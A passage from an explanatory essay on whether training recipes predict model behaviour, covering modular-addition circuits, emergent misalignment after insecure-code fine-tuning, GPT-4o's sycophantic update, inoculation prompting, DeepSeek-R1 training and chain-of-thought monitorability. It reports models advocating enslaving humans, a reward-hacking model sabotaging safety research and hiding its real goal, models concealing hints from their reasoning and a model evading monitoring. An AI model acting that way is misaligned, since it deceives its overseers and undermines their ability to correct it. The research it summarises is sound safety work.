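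Part of this disagreement is about the level of description. McCracken and colleagues say that their scheme allows different detailed implementations, just as two programmers can write the same search procedure with different data structures. The stronger claim, that natural clocks don't exist, directly contradicts Zhong and colleagues' reading of the same network. If the critics are right, the task matters more than the architecture, and a mechanism found in one network is more likely to turn up in others. Content knowledge would then transfer more easily between networks, though researchers would still have to gain it first by examining the inside of networks. Even with access to every weight of a tiny network, experts disagree about which algorithm it runs.

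### Deriving the waves from the training set-up

The best evidence for the linking premise comes from theorists who tried to work out by hand what the network contains. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) asked why networks learn waves when other arrangements of weights also get every sum right.

They started from the margin, which is the smallest gap, across all pairs of numbers, between the score of the right answer and the highest score of any wrong answer. A network could widen its margin by making all its weights larger, so they looked for the widest margin at a fixed total weight size. A known theorem gives a reason to expect training to find it. With very slight pressure towards small weights, the best possible solution also has the widest margin.

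In the network Morwani and colleagues studied, each unit has one set of weights for the first number, one for the second and one for the answers. Let û, v̂ and ŵ be the strengths of some frequency in these three sets. They proved that a unit's average contribution to the margin is proportional to the sum of û · v̂ · ŵ over all frequencies. Suppose the squares of all the strengths have to add up to 1. If all the unit's weight is in one frequency, each square is 1/3 and the product is (1/3)^1.5, or about 0.192. If the weight is divided equally between two frequencies, each square is 1/6, each product is about 0.068, and their sum is only about 0.136. Spreading the weight over more frequencies lowers the total further, so the best units each use a single frequency.

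This derives content from a recipe. Given the task, the architecture and the form of weight decay, it specifies the shape of every unit's weights, which is far more than a scaling law or a rule about starting weights can do. The linking premise therefore can't be dismissed as impossible in principle.

The assumptions are narrow, however. The network has one hidden layer and no attention, and its units square their input instead of using ReLU. The training set contains every possible pair. The proof uses an unusual measure of weight size. For sums modulo a prime p, the layer must have at least 4 × (p − 1) units, which is 448 when p is 113. The theorem describes the best solution but doesn't prove that gradient descent will reach it. In experiments that met these conditions, trained networks came close to the predicted margin. With ReLU and ordinary weight decay, most units were close to a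 single frequency but not exactly limited to it.

One prediction fails for the original network. The theorem requires at least one unit for every frequency, and a modulus of 113 has 56 frequencies, but Nanda and colleagues found five. McCracken and colleagues showed that the number of frequencies drops sharply when the network has more layers or learns its own embeddings, but they say they don't know why.

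Theorists have since relaxed some of the assumptions. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) follows the training of a two-layer network with squared units and predicts that the waves emerge one at a time. A study by He and colleagues, also of two-layer networks, proved that the frequencies within each unit compete, and that the one that starts out strongest and best aligned in the random starting weights wins. So even with a complete theory of this network, a theorist would need the starting weights to know which frequency each unit will use.

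As recently as October 2026, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* argued that earlier work had not fully explained why training on these sums produces waves. It notes that training doesn't have to find waves just because they can represent modular addition. It offers an explanation that starts from the statistics of the training data, again for two-layer networks.

Deriving a network's features is also not enough to determine its algorithm. Morwani and colleagues acknowledge that clocks and pizzas use the same waves in different ways. They also derived the features for some other operations, such as combining reorderings of a list. For that task, one group of researchers described an algorithm built from the features. McCracken and colleagues report that a second group then examined networks trained under identical conditions and found a different algorithm.

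Morwani and colleagues set out to explain what Nanda and colleagues had already found, so they knew what their theorem had to produce. Nobody seems to have predicted the clock beforehand, although the mathematics it uses is about two centuries old. Training the network required none of this mathematics, so someone who knows only the ideas that made the network work still doesn't know how it adds.

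Simon and colleagues compare the simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly to the hydrogen atom in physics. Modular addition is unusually well suited to an exact solution because all 12,769 answers follow from one rule, and every number plays the same part in it. A theorist can use that symmetry, which has no counterpart in ordinary text, to reduce the problem to separate waves.

### Addition in large language models

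Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe the universality hypothesis, the hope that similar features and circuits recur across tasks and models. If it is true, findings from toy networks may also apply to the largest ones.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) finds that some language models represent a number as a point on a kind of helix. One direction tracks the number's overall size, and four circles track its position in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The cycle of 10 works like a clock with ten hours, so it keeps only the last digit. To add 36 and 59 on this circle, 6 becomes 216 degrees and 9 becomes 324 degrees. They sum to 540 degrees, or 180 after a full turn, which corresponds to 5, the last digit of 95.

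These cycles fit the decimal system, unlike the arbitrary-looking frequencies in the small network. Someone might have guessed them from the training text, where people write numbers in base ten. But this fit also comes partly from the analysts' expectations. They included the cycle of 100 partly because it was strong in the data and partly because they expected our number system to influence the model.

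A way of representing numbers is also only part of a mechanism. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced a whole sum in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku used parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the answer, and another used the 6 and the 9 to work out that it must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method children learn at school of adding the ones, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

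Both methods give 95, so checking the answer would not have revealed the difference. The model had probably learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, and had separately learned to predict the next word when a sum appeared. Nothing in that training requires the explanation to match the calculation. A developer who wants to know how a model reached an answer therefore can't simply ask it, even about something as harmless as a two-digit sum.

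The small network is still much better understood than this. Nanda and colleagues could run all 12,769 inputs and compare every score with a formula. They write that even this took a lot of manual work, and that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks. The small network was also easier to study because almost all that remained after weight decay removed the memorised pairs was a short procedure, whereas a large language model also has to store an enormous number of facts. Addition is among the easiest of a language model's abilities to study because people already know what a correct method has to achieve. They have no such guide when they look for a model's goals, and studying the adding network gave them no practice at this because the recovered algorithm contains no goals.

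## Fine-tuning that changed a model's character unexpectedly

A chatbot's character, or how it tends to treat its users, is more closely related to its goals than its arithmetic ability is. Developers know exactly which examples and rewards they use to shape that character in post-training. In 2025, two changes to such training unexpectedly altered a model's character. One was an experiment, and the other reached ChatGPT users.

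### Insecure code and harmful answers

Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the experiment in February 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asks for help with code and the assistant replies with code that contains a security hole, without mentioning it. For example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the assistant's version also lets anyone with an account on the computer alter the copy.

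On new coding tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, it suggested a hitman. Asked for its philosophical thoughts about AI, it said that AIs should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues repeatedly asked eight questions of this kind and had an unmodified GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values. They discarded incoherent answers and counted any score below 30 as misaligned. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

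Three comparisons narrowed down the cause. Models trained in much the same way on secure code did not behave like this, so fine-tuning on code alone does not explain it. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not behave like this either, and the insecure-code model usually still refused such requests. The effect also largely disappeared when users in the training data asked for the same insecure code, for instance to teach a class on security. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intent in the training text matters more than the code itself.

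Fine-tuning can make a model misaligned even when the training text contains no sentences. In another experiment, researchers told a model to be evil and had it continue nearly 15,000 sequences of numbers, then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences, which often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The resulting model also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the questions had the same format as the training data. Other researchers have since produced misalignment with many narrow datasets. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 27% to 35% for models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data.

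### What researchers had expected

Before publishing, the project's team gave researchers a long list of possible experiments and results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility towards humans, according to Owain Evans, who supervised the project and is quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025).

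Once they knew the result, some people disagreed that it was surprising. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes one who found it "fairly straightforward", since the researchers had deliberately trained the model to work against its users. Evans replied by pointing to the survey. The survey was small, as he told 80,000 Hours in *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, but its respondents did not know the results, so it is better evidence than anyone's recollection of what they had expected. Betley and colleagues also say in their paper's supplementary notes that they know of nobody who had predicted this type of behaviour.

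The researchers had the whole training recipe, including every example. This was a favourable case for working out what a model would do from how it was trained, because the change was very small and they already knew how the original model behaved.

### The update that flattered users

OpenAI's case involved a subtler fault and far more people. Sycophancy, in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, is a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

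During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

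A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Training can therefore reward flattery without anyone intending it, even when both signals are sensible.

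The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and no test before release measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update despite these impressions because the other results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

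By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Unlike the insecure-code result, this was a familiar kind of fault, and the use of thumbs-up ratings was a fairly obvious reason to look for it. But OpenAI had not measured sycophancy in this particular model, so it did not know whether the model had the fault.

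### Goblins

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gave a similar account of a less serious fault. It reported that after the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI noticed this in November 2025 but did not find it alarming. Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and the company looked into it again.

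ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities. One of them, Nerdy, accounted for only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. OpenAI compared answers that mentioned the creatures with answers to the same tasks that didn't. It found that the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style had unintentionally given higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

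The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because the company reused the model's own answers as training examples, so each round made goblins more likely in the next. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to reduce the mentions of goblins.

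OpenAI was able to solve this puzzle by counting words and comparing rewards, without working out any mechanism inside the network, because the fault showed up as a particular word.

### Features for a bad character

Emergent misalignment is harder to trace by counting words, since the harmful answers have little in common with the training text. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first reproduced the effect by training models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

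The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's middle-layer activity while it read ordinary pre-training text, which produced 2.1 million features. They then ran 44 test questions through the model before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and picked the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most. To find out which of these influenced the model's behavior, they steered the model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activity at every token. Ten features stood out because adding them made the original model give misaligned answers and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models behave better.

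Wang and colleagues interpreted these features by reading the texts that activated them most. The strongest feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responded to toxic speech by morally questionable characters and to prompts meant to get round a model's rules by having it play a character. Several others responded to sarcasm, including long satirical passages of bad advice.

This suggests how training on a narrow fault could have such a broad effect. During pre-training, the model learns to imitate the many kinds of characters in its training text. Fine-tuning on insecure code lowers the loss by making insecure code more probable, and one way to do this is to strengthen a character who would write it, along with that character's other habits. Evans makes a similar argument based on simplicity, that an assistant who is malicious about Python and kind about everything else would be a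 very odd personality, and pre-training text probably contains few examples of one.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four models with public weights. Steering single features raised misalignment in well-behaved models to as much as 62% and returned misaligned models nearly to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text that matched the features, they found stories about villains, domination and harmful machines or people.

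*Position* (2026) reports that models also gave misaligned answers after fine-tuning on harmless but odd preferences. The rates were 5.88% for aesthetic tastes and 4.52% for scatological ones, similar to the 4.01% in an earlier experiment with insecure code. If a model can pick up a malicious character from peculiar taste in music, then either it associates the two for some unobvious reason, or persona features are only part of the explanation.

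Examining the model's internals revealed something that ordinary tests had missed. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, the toxic persona feature became clearly more active with only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Harmful answers appeared only when about 25% of the health advice data or 75% of the code data was bad. Someone watching this feature could have stopped before the model's answers changed.

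That person would first have needed to know which feature to watch. Wang and colleagues already knew what the fault was and had questions that brought it out. To check whether they needed the questions, they compared feature activity on the fine-tuning examples alone, and the toxic persona and three sarcastic personas were still among the 100 features that had risen most. But they could only tell which of the 100 caused harm by steering each one and testing for a known fault. They call their case relatively straightforward.

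Wang and colleagues retrained the insecure-code model on secure code for only 35 steps of four examples each, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, lowering the score to 0.5%, although the advice was unrelated to the original fault. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not quite returned to normal after 180 steps.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

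It would be better to prevent the spread in the first place. In the insecure-code experiments, the effect largely vanished when the user asked for insecure code. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this finding into a method in *Inoculation Prompting*. They begin every training example with an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when they use the model.

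Tan and colleagues' simplest demonstration used answers to school mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers teaches a model both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to each example, the model learned to answer in English, often in capitals. When they instead added an instruction about capitals, the model learned to answer in Spanish with normal capitalization.

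They think this works because the instruction makes the training text more predictable to the model. Gradient descent raises the model's score for each token in that text in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave the token. Suppose a model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The instruction then reduces 1 − p from 0.99 to 0.05, so the increase in score is about a twentieth as large, and training does little to make the model speak Spanish everywhere.

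To test the idea, Tan and colleagues first taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. The instruction "You are Bob" then protected against Spanish about as well as an instruction that named the language. "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals, and they couldn't explain why.

The method also worked on emergent misalignment. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misaligned answers after training on insecure code, on examples of cheating, and on unpopular artistic tastes, such as out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each case. Small changes in wording mattered. For insecure code, instructions that mentioned malice worked better than ones that mentioned only evil. Tan and colleagues found that some system prompts about coding could still bring out misaligned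 answers in the treated models.

### Faults that standard tests miss

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this last problem in *Conditional misalignment* and found it was common. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. They then asked the same questions, using a system prompt to tell the model to write its answer as a piece of Python text. With only 20% insecure code in the training data, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, as were 31.2% of GPT-4.1's.

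In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes containing poison. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

Dubiński and colleagues also retrained insecure-code models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. These models could pass the usual tests and still give misaligned answers to questions with cues from coding, so the 0.1% misalignment that Wang and colleagues measured after 35 steps may partly reflect which questions they asked. In inoculated models, the inoculating instruction brought the misalignment back, and so did harmless instructions of a similar form. Even GPT-4.1 trained on the comparison examples, in which users asked for insecure code, gave misaligned answers when the question mentioned an educational purpose.

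These remedies often remove misalignment on ordinary questions and make it rarer on questions that contain the cues. But a developer who relied on a clean test result would be wrong about what the model had learned.

### Learning to cheat

The insecure-code experiment was contrived, because no company would choose to train a model on 6,000 concealed security holes. But a company might easily reward cheating by accident. Developers train coding models on tasks that a program marks automatically, and a model can sometimes get a passing mark without doing the work.

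Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the researchers used real coding environments from Claude's development. As Evans describes in his interview, some of the tasks had loopholes, and the model learned to exploit them. As it did so, it developed other bad behaviours unrelated to the tasks. When the researchers used the model as a coding assistant on a real safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work.

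The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* quotes the researchers' view that the deception arose "solely as an unintended consequence" of learning to cheat. The reasoning behind inoculation prompting would predict the headline's finding. If the instructions forbid cheating and training rewards it anyway, every rewarded example of cheating shows an assistant defying its instructions. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has since used inoculation prompting in training its own models. In smaller experiments, they found that it leaves less hidden misalignment when a model trains on its own answers.

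How far the misbehaviour spreads seems to depend on details of the training. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, and the toxic persona feature was more active than before.

### Correcting a fault after finding it

These cases support Pope and Belrose's claim that training gives developers good control over a system whose mechanisms they don't understand. OpenAI withdrew the flattering model within days, and a few dozen training steps removed most of the effect of 6,000 bad examples. Neither fix required fully understanding the network. Inoculation also lets developers prevent some faults without looking inside the network at all.

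In every case, however, developers corrected the fault only after someone had noticed it. They change the training, measure the result and change the training again, a process that works only as well as the measurement. OpenAI's measurements did not cover sycophancy in April 2025. The goblins persisted in another model because the cause took months to find. Dubiński and colleagues' models seemed harmless unless someone asked them about fishing.

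Faults can also go unnoticed inside a company. Laboratories keep "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, to measure what a model could do without safeguards. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject. Evans says that some of Anthropic's helpful-only models were somewhat malicious, which no one there had intended, though staff were using them to develop later models. *Mis-generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning* finds that such faults can be avoided, for example by adding questions about the model's character to its training.

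Pope and Belrose could fairly answer that the loop is improving. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and researchers now know to look for emergent misalignment. Most of these faults were easy to see once people asked the right question. The loop is least reliable for faults that appear only in rare circumstances or do damage before anyone can restore the old version.

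### Character and goals

These results don't prove that the models had harmful internal goals, because a feature can make a model talk like a villain without making it pursue a goal. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as "diffuse, non-goal-directed". Praising Nazis and recommending sleeping pills to a bored user don't serve a common goal, and the same model often answers the same question well.

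*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes a less alarming explanation, that fine-tuning on insecure code only removes an assistant's polished manner. When its researchers asked GPT-4o to guess who had written various answers, GPT-4o judged the insecure-code model's answers far more likely to be human. But Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model that had no post-training, and so no such manner to lose. It gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code but not after training on secure code. They warn that the exact rates are uncertain, because this model answered everything in code and the judge could not always tell an insecure answer from a malicious one. Even so, the difference between the two versions suggests that losing a polished manner can't be the whole explanation.

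Anthropic's cheating model comes closer to having a goal, since sabotaging a research project takes some persistence. In a passage of its reasoning that Evans recalls, it wrote that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, and that it would tell people something more agreeable. In The Decoder's example, it wrote that its real objective was to hack Anthropic's servers. A model with one stable goal would presumably name the same one each time, unless it regarded hacking the servers as a way to get reward. Researchers can check auditors' answers in experiments where they plant a goal for the auditors to find, but nobody planted one in this model, so nobody can say whether it was actually pursuing either goal.

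## Reasoning models, whose working can partly be read

Researchers could read what Anthropic's cheating model wrote about its goals because it worked through its tasks in text before acting. Developers now train many models, known as reasoning models, to do this at length. This text, called the chain of thought, gives people partial access to a model's plans.

Reasoning models came from a new kind of post-training, not from larger pre-training alone. The Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), using a network it had already pre-trained, DeepSeek-V3-Base. With ordinary post-training, this network solved 39.2% of the problems in the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. With the new post-training, built around answers that a program could check, the same network solved 79.8%. DeepSeek put the computing cost of the new training at $294,000.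 OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o1, had scored 79.2%, but DeepSeek described its own method in detail.

### Rewarding the right answer

By 2022 researchers had found that a model solves more problems when the prompt includes a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". Developers also trained models on worked solutions. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that solutions written by people held models back, partly because people often leave out their checking and second thoughts. They trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, without worked solutions.

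At each training step, the program gave the model 32 questions with known answers and told it to write its reasoning, then its answer, in separately marked sections. The model made 16 attempts at each question. The attempts differed because the program picked each token at random, following the model's probabilities. A simple rule gave an attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the known one and 0 if it didn't. For coding problems, the program ran the model's code on test cases instead. A second reward, with equal weight, went to attempts that followed the required format. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network as the judge because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges.

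The program then compared each attempt with the others at the same question:

A = (r − m)/s

Here r is the attempt's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Suppose all 16 attempts follow the format, so only correctness affects the reward, and four are correct. Then m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets a value of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one attempt is correct, it gets about 3.9, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question.

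Gradient descent made the tokens in attempts with positive values more likely and the tokens in other attempts less likely, within limits that kept each change small. This included the reasoning tokens, so the model came to repeat the kinds of working that tended to precede correct answers. A common earlier method used a second network, usually about as large as the model, to estimate how well an unfinished attempt would turn out. This is hard to estimate when the model may later revise what it has written. Comparing finished attempts makes the second network unnecessary.

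DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer from 16 attempts. Its working grew steadily to thousands of tokens, although no reward depended on length. Words such as "mistake", "check" and "however" became five to seven times as common.

### What DeepSeek knew about the result

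DeepSeek's researchers had expected training without human examples to let new ways of reasoning emerge, and a trial with a smaller model had gone well. But they didn't specify a method of reasoning, so they had to read the model's output to learn which methods it used. Their paper includes a passage in which a partly trained R1-Zero stops in the middle of some algebra, writes "wait" three times and starts again. The researchers call this an "aha moment" for themselves as well as for the model.

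The word "wait" was almost absent early in training and became much more common after about step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as the model's own development, but the higher length limit may account for part of the change. At step 8,200 its engineers doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and both length and accuracy jumped.

Counting words doesn't show what they do, either. A model might write "wait" and then check a step, or it might have picked up the word because successful attempts often contain it. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, thought it was too early to draw conclusions about what goes on inside DeepSeek's models, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*.

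R1-Zero's working was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the version meant for users, DeepSeek had people rewrite some of the working in a conversational style and used another model to produce more in the same style. It then trained R1 on thousands of these examples. It also added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek warns that R1's vivid, first-person style mainly reflects these engineering choices rather than a humanlike intelligence.

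### New abilities or old ones

Reinforcement learning could raise a model's scores by teaching it to solve new problems, or by making it more reliable at problems it already solved occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* by giving models many attempts at each problem, before and after the training. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

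In an invented example, the original model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, while the trained model solves A in 90% and never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45% and the original 6%. With 256 attempts at each, the trained model still solves only A, while the original almost certainly solves both, since its chance of solving B at least once is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or more than 99%.

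Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised accuracy with one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

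They also took solutions that a trained model had written for two competition problems and measured the probability that the original model assigned to them. It was about the same as for the original model's own more likely solutions, which suggests that the original model could have written them. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's working did better than its original version, however many attempts each was allowed.

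In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) objected that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of producing the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if both its working and its answer were correct. By this measure, reinforcement learning helped at every number of attempts, and the improvement began early in training.

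The objection is a good one for mathematics, but it doesn't overturn the earlier results. Yue and colleagues had checked by hand the problems that the original models rarely solved, and found at least one correct piece of working for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems and five of six AIME problems. The pattern was the same in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by luck. However, the hand checks covered few problems, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would let the trained models pull ahead.

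DeepSeek's own conclusion is closer to theirs. The company writes that pre-trained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and notes that DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. Some web pages in its training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. A later version of *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites a 2026 study by Morris and colleagues which also suggests that this training mostly activates or rearranges existing abilities.

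Neither answer supports the linking premise. If the abilities were already there, DeepSeek had built a network that could reason far better than its ordinary post-training revealed. If they were new, the training produced methods nobody had designed. The people who know this recipe best still disagree about which happened, and they investigate by sampling from finished models and inspecting the results.

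### Why the working reveals anything

For each token, a transformer passes information up through a fixed number of layers. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a token that the model writes and then reads. A calculation that needs more successive steps than the layers allow must therefore pass through the text, as a person multiplying two long numbers has to write down the intermediate results.

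In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make the case for reading a model's chain of thought. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. They argue that on hard enough tasks a model needs this text as working memory, and that people can usually read it because pre-training taught the model to use words as people do. Models also tend to reason in text when they don't need to, but further training could change this habit.

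Reinforcement learning on checkable answers also makes the working more revealing, because the reward depends on the answer and the model is under no direct pressure to make its reasoning look good. Korbak and colleagues report that models exploiting a flaw in a test have written things like "Let's hack" in their working. Claude, by contrast, gave its mistaken account of how it had added two numbers only after finishing the sum.

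In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to. A policy researcher told Kahn (2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*) that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could piece together what had happened.

Of the cases so far, this one best supports the linking premise, because a change that made models more capable also made them easier to read. DeepSeek did think that marking off the reasoning would help people analyse it. But the working is in words mainly because DeepSeek started from a language model, which can do more calculation by writing more text.

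### Planted hints

Readable working is useful only if it reflects what led to the answer. In 2025 Anthropic tested this by slipping hints about the answer into questions. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, as The Decoder reports. In another, the researchers told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and gave it the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether the hint appeared in its working.

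*Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, the researchers' summary, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time on average, and R1 39% of the time. In If Anyone Builds It, their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point to signs of such "infidelity" and write that the fact that these models think partly in English helps "not as much as you might hope".

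The models could have answered these questions without writing anything down, so the test measured their habit of reporting an influence, not what happens when they need the text as working memory. Anthropic's researchers make this point too. They think monitoring might still help people notice bad behaviour, but is unlikely to catch rare catastrophic behaviour reliably in settings like theirs.

Reasoning models still seem to be an improvement on earlier models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) finds that they mention such cues significantly more often than ordinary models do. It suggests that rule-based rewards are the reason, though only the companies that trained many of these models know exactly how they did it.

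The rates also vary widely with the test. In *Lie to Me* (2026), R1 acknowledged hints 66.6% of the time, averaged over five kinds of hint. Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, acknowledged 96.4% of hints that involved the grader but only 24.2% of those that invited it to agree with someone. A developer evidently cannot measure a single rate of honesty once and rely on it. Anthropic has since said that some newer models no longer use the hints, which would make the test useless for them, though *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* argues otherwise.

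Researchers call a chain of thought monitorable if it contains enough for a monitor to notice a problem, even if it doesn't fully account for how the model reached its answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a reader can follow the text and how much of the necessary reasoning it contains. A text that does well on both measures may still leave out a second line of reasoning that the answer didn't require, so a chain of thought that shows no harmful goal is weak evidence that the model has none.

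### How developers could lose this access

Korbak and colleagues warn that monitorability may depend on how companies train models today. With much more reinforcement learning, the working could drift away from ordinary language, because only the answer earns a reward. If developers instead reward the working for its style or for looking harmless, the working may become a less accurate guide to how the model decides. New architectures could also let models reason at length without writing anything.

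DeepSeek had already done some of this. It scored R1's helpfulness on the final summary alone, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, but it scored harmlessness on the working as well. That could make the model reason more safely or merely make the text look safer, and the reward would be the same either way. The reward for using one language made the working easier to read, but not necessarily more faithful.

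OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its GPT-6 Astra model in September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model's system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI adds that the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

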